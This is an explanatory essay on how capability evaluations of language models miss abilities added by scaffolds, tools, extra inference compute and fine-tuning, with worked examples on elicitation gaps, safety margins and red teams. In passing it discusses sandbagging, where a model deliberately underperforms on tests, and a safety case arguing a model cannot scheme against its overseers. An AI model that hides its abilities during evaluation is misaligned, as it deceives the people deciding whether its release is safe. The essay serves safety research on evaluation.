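# How capability evaluations miss abilities gained through scaffolds, tools, extra compute and fine-tuning

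## What a capability evaluation measures and what it holds fixed

A capability evaluation is a test meant to show what an AI model can do. Companies that build large language models run these tests before release, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. Some tests consist of exam questions in biology or mathematics. Others give the model access to a computer and have it repair a piece of software or break into a practice network. People use the results to compare models and track progress. When an ability could help someone do serious harm, they also use the results to decide whether a model is safe to release.

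An evaluator has to choose a model's instructions, software and limits, and the same model may do more under other choices. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the term "non-model gain" in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* for a rise in capability that does not come from a better base model. Such gains can come from better surrounding software, more computing time per task and narrow further training by other people. Goemans and colleagues argue that developers will find it increasingly hard to anticipate all of these gains before release.

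Results on human exams also depend on how a question is asked. Many people could not name the capital of Laos if asked, but would pick Vientiane from a list that also included London, Paris and Rome. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, uses this example to argue that AI evaluations are experiments that yield evidence about a system under specific conditions, so a claim about other conditions needs its own evidence.

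### From trained weights to a score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model repairs software. The developer has already pre-trained it on an enormous body of text, producing a base model that is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer has then post-trained the model to follow instructions and, if it is a recent one, to reason at length before answering. The weights now stay fixed unless somebody trains the model again. The setup is everything around the weights during a test.

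The setup begins with the prompt, the text that gives the model its task. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, compares four public programs that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The programs word the instruction differently, and their default "temperature" (how much chance enters the choice of each word) ranges from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the wording and temperature for one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain with so few questions. So the prompt probably matters little for a modern reasoning model on a simple test, though it matters more when the model has to act.

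A model needs a scaffold to act. The scaffold is a program that sends the task to the model, executes any command in the reply, feeds back the result, and repeats the process. It also supplies tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a calculator. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the scaffold and the model together, as the AI developer Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

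Evaluators also limit inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while working on a task. They usually count it in tokens, the pieces of text that the model reads or writes. A token budget is the most tokens the model may use on one attempt. If the budget runs out while the model is halfway through a repair, the attempt normally counts as a failure.

The evaluator also decides how many attempts to allow and how to count them. A common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

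pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A stricter measure, pass^k, counts a task as solved only if all k attempts succeed, which has probability p^k. If a model solves a task 75% of the time, its pass@3 is about 98% and its pass^3 is about 42%. The evaluator could report either number from the same runs.

Last, a set of software tests, a second language model or a human expert has to grade the outcome. Graders can also hide ability. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, that found one such fault. If a task doesn't say where to save a script but the grader looks in one particular place, a correct script can fail. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is more likely broken than too hard.

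Some parts of an evaluation setup are accidental. Many models let the user choose how much reasoning to apply, but Epoch AI found that this setting did not reach one hosting provider, so gpt-oss performed the same there at all three reasoning levels. An evaluator who did not check would have concluded that extra reasoning does not improve this model's performance.

### What a static benchmark fixes, and why

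A static benchmark is a fixed set of tasks. Evaluators run it under a fixed procedure and summarize the results in one score. The procedure specifies the prompt, scaffold, tools, token budget, number of attempts and grading, so only the model changes from one test to the next. This procedure is often minimal. *The Capability Frontier*, a paper on how benchmarks understate performance, says that benchmarks typically report the accuracy of one model on one run.

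Evaluators fix so much of the setup mainly so that they can compare models. If one team tests model A with an excellent scaffold and another tests model B with a poor one, readers can learn little about the models from the difference in scores. But a fixed setup can also bias the comparison, since a prompt or scaffold that suits A may suit B badly. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, says that evaluators should always grade outputs in the same way. How strictly they should standardise the way outputs are produced depends on the purpose of the evaluation, because a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what that model could do. Epoch AI similarly says that a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models as agents, but that finding out what the frontier can do requires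 the leading products, which makes results somewhat harder to reproduce.

The other reason is cost. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of computer intrusion in which an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that rate, a suite of 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost roughly $10,000 for one model in one setup, and testing further scaffolds or sets of tools would multiply that cost. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, notes that automated benchmarks are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

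Low caps also used to have little effect on results. AISI reports that until recently most models stopped making progress early in a long task, so a larger budget mainly added cost.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods: prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, a scaffold, and several copies of the model that criticise one another. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model achieves with better elicitation. Evaluators can also adjust the setup until it suits only the particular test items, so NAAIMES tells them to adjust it on one set of items and report results on another.

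Capability curves and time horizons are two other ways to report results, and both give more information than a percentage. A capability curve plots a model's score against the inference compute it is allowed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends it because a single score doesn't show the compute budget, and is only a lower bound if the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It is easier to picture than a benchmark score, but it depends on the setup in the same way.

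### How a score becomes a decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The threshold may describe the ability in words, such as giving a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. The developer must then also decide which test results would count as evidence of that ability. If the results stay below that level, the developer releases the model with ordinary protections. Otherwise, the developer must either hold the model back or first add protections, such as tighter security for the weights or filters on what users can ask.

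Goemans and colleagues use the term "model-level governance" for measures based on a model's capability profile. These measures work only as well as developers can find dangerous abilities before release. Some developers and researchers therefore want a safety margin between a measured score and a threshold, to allow for gains the test did not capture. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed such a "safety buffer" in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, with protections starting below the level that evaluators consider hazardous.

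### Four routes by which the same base model comes to do more

Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a house move gets one long answer. A program called a **scaffold** could instead have the model write a list of jobs, work through them one at a time, and check each against the moving date. The model's weights are identical, but it no longer has to get everything right in one reply.

A model without tools can only guess tomorrow's train times from the text it was trained on, but with a web browser it can look up the timetable.

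A user can spend more inference compute on a hard logic puzzle by letting the model reason for twenty minutes instead of twenty seconds, or by asking it ten times and keeping the answer that checks out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that several developers have adopted this kind of scaling and that its use is now widespread.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks. A hospital might fine-tune a model on several thousand of its discharge letters so that it writes new ones in the hospital's format without lengthy instructions. Fine-tuning is the only one of the four routes that changes the model's weights.

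In practice people combine these techniques. Toolformer, a small model from 2023, learned through fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Davidson and colleagues used it to illustrate the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement a technique brings. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ would without it, the gain is C′/C. Toolformer beat GPT-3, a model trained with about 20 times as much compute, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so its gain on those benchmarks was more than 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

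Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. Even if a calculator improves a model's arithmetic as much as 20 times the training would, it doesn't make the model as useful overall, because extra training helps with nearly everything. The low cost of these enhancements probably matters more for evaluation. Very few organisations can train a frontier model, but a great many can write a scaffold, buy more tokens or, given access, fine-tune.

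(Other taxonomies cut the field differently. Goemans and colleagues put scaffolds, tools and narrow fine-tuning together under "systems gain", and add "asset gain" for what a model could do with restricted resources such as classified data, which the original testers would not have had.)

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 tasks that represent a dangerous skill in computer intrusion, and a rule that a model solving at least 30% of them needs stronger safeguards before release. The developer tests one model in three setups.

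| Setup (same weights each time) | Tasks solved | Against the 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt, one reply | 5% | Below |
| Tools, small token budget | 20% | Below |
| Tools, large token budget | 35% | Above |

With the bare prompt, the model has to write a complete attack without running any of it, and most attempts fail because of small errors. With a command line and a simple scaffold to operate it, the model can run its program, read the error message and fix the fault, and it solves 15 more tasks. With the larger token budget, it solves another 15, on which it had been making progress when the tokens ran out.

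A developer who ran only the bare prompt would release the model with ordinary safeguards, believing there was a wide safety margin. A developer who ran the most generous setup would have to stop and add protections. The model is the same in both cases, and a user with a command line and money for tokens gets the 35% performance whichever setup the developer tested. With 100 tasks, the standard error at 35% is just under 5 points, so it is somewhat uncertain whether the model is truly above 30%, but the rise from 5% to 35% is far too large to be noise.

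The elicitation gap is at least 30 points for the bare prompt and 15 for the test with tools. A safety margin helps only if it is about as large as the shortfall. A 10-point margin would have caught the model in the test with tools. With the bare prompt, the developer would have needed a 25-point margin, which means imposing strong safeguards on any model that solves 5 tasks in 100. In a similar illustration from AISI, only the token budget changes, and a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million.

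### Hidden abilities, added abilities and abilities of the whole system

Saying that the model in this example could solve 35% of the tasks all along treats three different situations as one.

In the first case, the model had the ability but did not show it. It may have misread the instructions, or its safety training may have led it to refuse. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open problems, that a benchmark score cannot distinguish such a case from inability. Success after a change of wording that gives no hint about the solution would be good evidence of a hidden ability.

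Fine-tuning can also add an ability by changing the weights so that the model can do something no prompt could get it to do before. Some abilities belong to the whole system, including its tools. For example, a model that gets twelve-digit arithmetic wrong on its own can use a calculator to solve a word problem that the calculator could not read.

A model's abilities are hard to separate from what the evaluator adds. Anwar and colleagues hold that even in the simplest use, a language model is one part of a system, and the other part is the elicitation protocol, meaning the prompt or the fine-tuning process. In their example, a model that can add will multiply if a prompt fully explains and demonstrates how to do it by repeated addition. They think there is no clear answer at present to whether the prompt revealed an ability or taught one. They warn that evaluators may credit the model with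 something the protocol supplied, which is the opposite of the usual worry that evaluations miss abilities. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples raises the same difficulty, since so little training might only bring out what was already there.

A scaffold makes it hard to tell whether a success shows a hidden ability of the model or an ability of the whole system. On the 15 tasks that the invented model solved once it had a command line, perhaps it could always fix its errors and had lacked the opportunity. The success could equally be credited to the loop, because the model had no information about the error until the computer reported it. Pasting the error message into a plain prompt by hand would settle part of the question. If the model then repairs the program, the skill of repair is in the weights, but the computer still found the fault. If the scaffold also includes an expert's plan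 for the task, even less of the credit is due to the model.

Anwar and colleagues suggest that game theory might help divide the credit, and mention the Shapley value, which gives each component the average of what it adds across every order in which the components could be added. In the invented example, the model alone solves 5 tasks, the tools alone solve none, and together they solve 20. The model adds 5 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 12.5. The tools add 0 if they come first and 15 if they come second, so their share is 7.5. Anwar and colleagues consider it an open problem whether this is the right way to divide credit for an ability.

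The division hardly matters for the release decision, because a person who has the model and the tools can solve all 20 tasks, but it does affect what the evaluator should do next. Better prompts may be enough to uncover a hidden ability, whereas an ability that fine-tuning could add will show up only if somebody fine-tunes the model as part of the test. If the ability belongs to the whole system, the evaluator has to ask who else could assemble the other parts. Goemans and colleagues note that the recipe for a scaffold spreads freely once it is known, so almost anyone may be able to build one.

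## Why a test of one setup shows only a lower bound

A developer who sees a model solve 20% of a set of tasks in one setup has learned only that it can solve at least 20% of them. Let score(m, s) be the result of model m in setup s. What the model can do in the best hands is then

best(m) = the highest score(m, s) over every setup s that anyone could build.

A test in one setup yields one of these scores. Leaving aside chance and faulty grading, that score can't be higher than best(m), which is what people mean when they call an evaluation a lower bound. Testing more setups can raise the best score found so far but never lowers it.

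### What success and failure prove

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) applies this asymmetry to safety decisions. When a model finds a class of security flaw, or manipulates people in a controlled study, the evaluator knows for certain that it can do so, and safeguards must deal with at least that much. But even a success supports a fairly narrow conclusion. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of other questions from the same set, but attackers don't choose their problems from a standard set. The model may do considerably better on the real task than on the test.

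A model's failure at a task proves much less than its success, because someone may later succeed with the same model by fine-tuning it, building a scaffold or finding a new way to interact with it. In Project Naptime, for example, a new scaffold greatly raised an existing model's score on a test of exploiting software flaws. Barnett and Thiergart also point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material in its prompt. If an evaluator splits a dangerous task into parts and the model narrowly fails every part, the model looks safe, but it might learn the missing skills from documents that a user supplies.

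Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluators have no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. When a score stops rising, the model may have reached its limit, or the testers may have run out of ideas. Extrapolating a capability curve can help estimate the effect of a larger token budget, but it can't predict the effect of a scaffold that nobody has written. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that no evaluation, however thorough, can set an upper bound on what a model can do as long as evaluators judge ability by observed behaviour.

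This seems right as a matter of logic, but it is true of any search that finds nothing, and such searches can still be good evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks it as likely as not that a model has some dangerous ability, and that the test would reveal the ability 90% of the time if it were there. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the ability is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

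If the test would reveal the ability only half the time, a negative result lowers the probability that the model has it only to 33%. This figure depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody knows because there is no check on elicitation. Evaluators can estimate the rate for techniques they already have, but hardly for techniques that don't exist yet.

The same problem affects safety margins. Evaluators who rely on a margin expect to see weaker "precursor" abilities some time before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart note that better elicitation could raise the precursor and the dangerous ability together. A model could then go from below the warning level to above the dangerous level without a new training run, and the developer would have no time to respond.

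### When testers can stand in for attackers

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, is more hopeful. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on risk in one particular deployment, rather than on everything the model could ever do. The developer first picks a measure of that risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that the model inserts into company code each month. The developer then chooses a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one. Testers elicit the best performance they can on the proxy, and the developer extrapolates from that to the original measure of risk.

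The developer can't invite real criminals to try the model, so it employs a red team, people who play the part of attackers. If the red team is at least as good at getting dangerous work out of the model as the attackers it stands in for, those attackers should do no better than the red team did. Redwood Research calls such a red team a "bounding adversary". The developer then only needs to match the best score those attackers could reach, rather than find best(m).

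Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the likely lone attackers combined, and each is probably more skilled. Whether the bound holds then depends mostly on labour and skill. This is much easier to judge than whether a model lacks an ability, because a developer can count its testers, check their qualifications and compare them with what is known about past attackers.

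Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle for misuse by people. Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. A nation state might also outmatch the evaluators, and its secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge by how much. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 overlooked important threats or elicited too little capability.

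Developers could answer this with evidence about their testers, but don't always do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's policy at 50% for justifying that its elicitation matches the efforts of likely attackers. The policy lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, but gives no empirical argument that these are enough and doesn't connect them to what attackers might do.

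A large red team is also of limited use if the model does worse in the test than it would in deployment. The model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or it might be reluctant to do anything harmful. It might also imitate a human's approach to the task when a different approach would work better for the model. Redwood Research discusses two remedies. Testers can use a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request, or they can fine-tune the model on tasks like those in the test.

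Fine-tuning removes underperformance only if the training penalises it, and for some tasks nobody can demonstrate or recognise the model's best work. For example, on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. An agent trained to copy the experts might lose a habit that works well for it. Researchers can test an elicitation method by making a model hide an ability and then trying to recover it, but this shows only that the method can recover performance somebody has already seen.

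The disagreement has come up over Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning covertly working against the people in charge of it. DeepMind based this partly on the model's poor results on tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the tests observed behaviour on particular tasks, while the claim concerned the absence of an internal ability. The reviewers draw on experience in safety-critical industries, and hold that behavioural tests alone can't give enough assurance for a high-stakes release of a system whose workings nobody can inspect.

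### Why the bound expires

Redwood Research limits its argument to what it calls stationary deployments, in which neither the model nor its environment changes. Most real deployments don't meet this condition for long. Suppose a red team tests a model in January and falls well short of a dangerous result. In June a university group publishes a scaffold that keeps agents on track during long tasks, and in August a company releases a cheap fine-tuning method. An attacker in September can use both. The weights haven't changed and the attacker is no cleverer, but the January result is no longer an upper bound on what the attacker can do with the model.

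New methods also change who counts as a capable attacker. If a technique cuts the cost of fine-tuning from a million dollars to a thousand, many more people can do what once took a well-funded laboratory. A red-team test that gave a good estimate of what small groups could do in January might therefore be out of date by September.

If the developer calls it back, a red team can keep up with small groups of attackers by reading the same published research, but it can't keep up with everyone who does that research. Redwood Research says a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". Redwood suggests forecasting improvements or repeating the evaluation as conditions change, treating a changing deployment as a series of short fixed ones. Each result then holds until the next important technique appears, and the developer will need time to notice that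 technique and test it.

Repeated testing also relies on the developer being able to act on a bad result. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can restrict access or add filters, but once the weights are public, it can only warn people. For this reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on governing AI in hacking, calls for elicitation testing before any release that the developer can't reverse.

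### Gains that arrive after the test

Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gain" for later improvements that come from neither pre-training nor the developer's own standard post-training. If a developer uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason, that counts as model progress, and a test of the finished model will include it. The improvement a customer gets by later fine-tuning the model for one narrow job is a non-model gain.

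| Type of gain | What somebody adds | Example | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | More computation per task | A 4-billion-parameter open model matched o3-mini at its high setting by combining many of its own attempts | Anyone who can pay for the tokens |
| Systems gain | A scaffold, tools, elaborate prompts or narrow fine-tuning | Big Sleep, Google's bug-hunting agent, found a previously unknown software flaw | People with some expertise, then anyone who has the recipe |
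| Asset gain | Restricted data, expertise or hardware | A government combines a model with secret weapons research | The few who hold the asset |

Goemans and colleagues care about inference gain largely because it lets weaker models substitute for stronger ones. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. An attacker who can use an open model this way may not need to get past a closed model's safeguards.

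Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most systems people build on top of a model don't advance the frontier of what AI can do. Basic tools help less as models become more broadly competent, but the researchers think complex arrangements of agents and tools may help more as models improve. If so, the elicitation gap could shrink for a simple test while growing for an ambitious attacker.

Asset gain is the hardest to estimate, because the people who could measure it can't publish the result. It is also limited to a few actors, so a test that misses it may still be a good guide to what ordinary criminals can do.

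Goemans and colleagues expect three further sources to matter later: embodiment, continual learning and diffusion. Embodiment means connecting a model to sensors and motors so that it can act physically. Continual learning means that the model goes on learning while people use it. Most current models don't, partly because learning new tasks tends to damage performance on old ones. If developers overcame this, the weights an evaluator tested might no longer exist a month later. Diffusion covers the effects of very many AI systems interacting. For example, trading agents in a financial market could set off a chain of failures that an evaluator didn't foresee, even after testing each agent thoroughly.

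There are three ways these gains can undermine governance that relies on testing the model. An "elicitation failure" occurs when the developer doesn't find out what people will be able to do with the model. A "mitigation failure" occurs when the developer finds an ability but can't prevent its misuse. "Overhang cost" is the expected harm from an ability the developer missed. It can grow even if developers get no worse at testing, because missing a fifth of what a model can do may be harmless when the model is weak but not when it is very strong.

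Goemans and colleagues focus on elicitation failure. They think the absolute limit of a model's capabilities is increasingly hard to determine, and note that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time. This is close to Redwood Research's approach of using testers as stand-ins for attackers, but with a time limit.

### Measuring a gain in training compute

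Evaluators would benefit from knowing how large such gains usually are, but a ten-point gain on a mathematics test isn't comparable to a ten-point gain on a coding test. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues put such gains on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much additional training compute would be needed to improve the score by the same amount.

Suppose a benchmark score rises by 4 points each time developers double the training compute. A new prompting technique, applied to an existing model, adds 12 points. Training alone would need 12 / 4 = 3 doublings to achieve the same improvement, so the compute-equivalent gain is 2³ = 8. In general, if a technique adds Δ points and each doubling adds b points, then

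compute-equivalent gain = 2^(Δ/b).

With the technique, the model reaches a given score with less training compute, which shifts the line to the left on a graph of score against training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this shift for software improvements in general.

Because the slope b is in the exponent, small errors in it change the result a lot. The same 12 points would correspond to a factor of 16 if the true slope were 3 points per doubling, and a factor of 64 if it were 2. The factor grows without limit as the slope approaches zero. A very large factor can therefore mean that the technique is excellent, or just that extra training does little for scores on that benchmark.

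Davidson and colleagues usually searched published papers for cases in which a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it, rather than fitting a slope. Each case puts a minimum on the technique's gain. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem, and a second model, fine-tuned to judge answers, picked the best. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters that simply gave its own answer. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

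The table gives five of their estimates. The last column shows how much more inference compute each technique uses than the plain model.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Above 13 on factual questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
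| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained judge | Above 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Above 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on general science, above 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues put the typical range of gains at 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. They concluded, as Barnett and Thiergart later did, that developers should treat a measured dangerous ability as a lower bound, since later enhancements might raise it.

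Because they relied on published results, Davidson and colleagues could compare only models that other researchers had tested. Two of their 13 estimates compare models from different families, which differ in design and training data as well as compute. Their estimate for step-by-step reasoning relies on a large model that Google trained on too little data for its size. A better-trained large model would have been harder to match, so the estimate is too high. Data from another set of models gave much lower figures.

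Some estimates depend on very little data. For one question-answering test, Davidson and colleagues had scores for only two models, which differed by 15 points and roughly tenfold in training compute. A tree-searching agent scored 39 points more than a simpler agent, so they estimated that the improvement was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. They called this very uncertain. For a hard mathematics benchmark, they fitted a line to scores and estimated a gain of 1,700 from the cleaned scientific text, and 1.2 million when the model also took a majority vote over many answers. They judged some of these figures implausibly high. Goemans and colleagues cite the survey for the idea that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute, but the direct comparison for this fine-tuning supports a figure of only 67.

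Selection probably also affects the reported gains, because researchers who invent a technique tend to test it where it does well and are more likely to include a larger model for comparison when that makes the technique look good. For agents, comparison with a larger model can fail entirely, because a model that can't run code or open a web page may fail a task at any size. Evaluators also can't multiply the gains from separate techniques. Two techniques that each give a tenfold gain probably give less than a hundredfold gain together, since both may fix some of the same errors, but Davidson and colleagues had too little data to say how much less.

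Controlled experiments would avoid many of these problems. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes one. Researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 with and without certain improvements and compared the compute needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. That experiment tested changes to training, so evaluators can't use it to estimate how much a scaffold helps. The 2023 survey is best read as a historical estimate that, for the models of that time, cheap techniques often improved performance on the tasks they suited about as much as a five- to thirtyfold increase in training compute.

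### Whether the base model is the real limit

Some people doubt that any of this changes the risk much. Scaffolds and extra tokens work only if the underlying model is good enough to use them, and Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. On this view, evaluators should worry mostly about the next base model.

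OpenAI's chief scientist gives a recent version of this view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), writing that the many methods for building modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and success is usually measured by the pretraining loss, which falls as the predictions improve. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the stronger claim that progress of this kind is the main way surprising new capabilities emerge.

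OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. If new base models improve at that rate, a better scaffold for an old one may soon seem unimportant.

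Models with almost the same pretraining loss can differ in general capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists the figures. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

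These comparisons show that the quality of pre-training alone doesn't determine what the finished model can do, but they don't show that outsiders can produce gains of the same size. OpenAI carried out the reinforcement learning for o1 and o3 itself, before release, so an evaluation of either finished model would have included the effect of that training, while a test of GPT-4o in 2024 would not have.

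Even if the base model sets the ultimate limit, a test can still mislead by scoring below that limit. If an evaluator measures 20% and the best possible setup would reach 40%, the evaluator has missed half of what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues add that dangerous results don't require the best model in the world. As cheap techniques improve the models that anyone can obtain, more people become able to do harm, even if the most capable systems are still built on frontier models.

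So the objection is a good reason to keep testing base models carefully, and Goemans and colleagues want to add to that testing, not replace it. But the objection gives no reason to think that a score from one setup is close to the limit of what a model can do.

### Whether reinforcement learning has already drawn out the easy gains

A more specific objection is that the gap used to be large but has mostly closed. In 2023, telling a model to think step by step often improved its performance. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, use tools and correct their own errors. This training finds good ways of working through far more attempts than a prompt engineer could make. A plain prompt and a simple scaffold might therefore be enough to show most of what a modern model can do.

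The gains from this training were large. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that o1, an early reasoning model, had a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond, the set of science questions. For a pair of Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Roughly half of that gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and considers the estimates highly uncertain.

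Some research suggests that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities the model already has. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in mathematics, found that the largest improvement came from selecting among reasoning patterns the model had acquired in pre-training, and that no new patterns appeared. If that holds in general, a model that has been through a lot of reinforcement learning should have less hidden ability left, because the training has already brought out much of it. But the result also implies that, before reinforcement learning, the model had a good deal of ability that a simple test would have missed.

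Results differ when models use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an open model with 7 billion parameters on 200 questions that required searching a small collection of texts. They then gave each version of the model 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five searches per attempt, and counted a question as within the model's reach if any attempt succeeded. This was meant to distinguish a new ability, which would let the model solve questions that the original never solved, from greater reliability, which would only make it solve the same questions more often.

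Some of the questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. Out of 100 such questions, the original model could solve 77 and the trained one 81, with five gained and one lost. On questions where the two searches were independent, the total rose from 82 to 86, again with five gained and one lost. On mathematics problems without tools, the total stayed at 84. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend an agent's abilities when the task requires it to combine several steps.

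The effect is small, and for either kind of search question alone it could easily be luck. If the training made no difference, six changed results would split five to one or more unevenly about a fifth of the time. For both kinds together, the split is ten to two, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that the original model could never succeed.

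Zhai and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training questions, and its total on the sequential questions fell from 77 to 73. The version trained by reinforcement learning solved nine of these questions that the imitation-trained copy couldn't, and the copy solved only one that the other version couldn't. This fits Redwood Research's worry that copying human demonstrations can hold a model back. An evaluator who fine-tuned only in this way could get a lower score than the model had before fine-tuning.

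Reinforcement learning can also miss abilities that a slightly different version of it would reach. If every attempt at a problem fails, all attempts earn the same reward and the training has nothing to strengthen. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way around this. The researchers sampled many attempts to find problems just beyond the model's reach, then gave a little guidance from a teacher on a few of those problems so that some attempts succeeded and ordinary reinforcement learning could take over. This improved the model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts more consistently than standard training did. Further training may therefore add abilities even after a developer has done its own reinforcement learning.

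*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled what this kind of training does to a model. It also finds that the amount of pre-training compute changes how a model learns in post-training. Each new base model might therefore bring a new gap that takes time to close.

The objection is probably right about mathematics and programming, at least for ordinary token budgets. Answers there are easy to check, developers have worked hard on them, and a clever prompt is unlikely to bring the improvements it did in 2023. The objection is much weaker for tasks that are hard to score. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved on most benchmarks, but about 10% showed almost no gain, and models seemed to benefit little on tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photo was taken. Many dangerous activities are long and messy and give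 no quick signal of success. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to train models to repair software, but usually none to train them to plan a biological attack.

Evaluators can roughly estimate the remaining gap by assuming that, with enough work, a model could do as well on a messy task as it already does on similarly difficult tasks it has been trained well on. If a model reliably completes programming jobs that take an expert a day, an evaluator might assume that, with better elicitation, it could complete a laboratory planning task that also takes an expert a day, even if it fails the current test. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but the estimate would still be reassuring for some models. However, the method depends on judging that two very different tasks are equally hard, and the time a human expert needs may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model.

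## Experiments that vary the compute spent on each task

The token budget is the easiest part of a setup to vary. An evaluator can keep the weights, prompt, scaffold and tools the same, let the model work ten times as long, and see how many more tasks it solves. AISI published three such studies in 2026. The gains were large on some kinds of task and close to zero on others.

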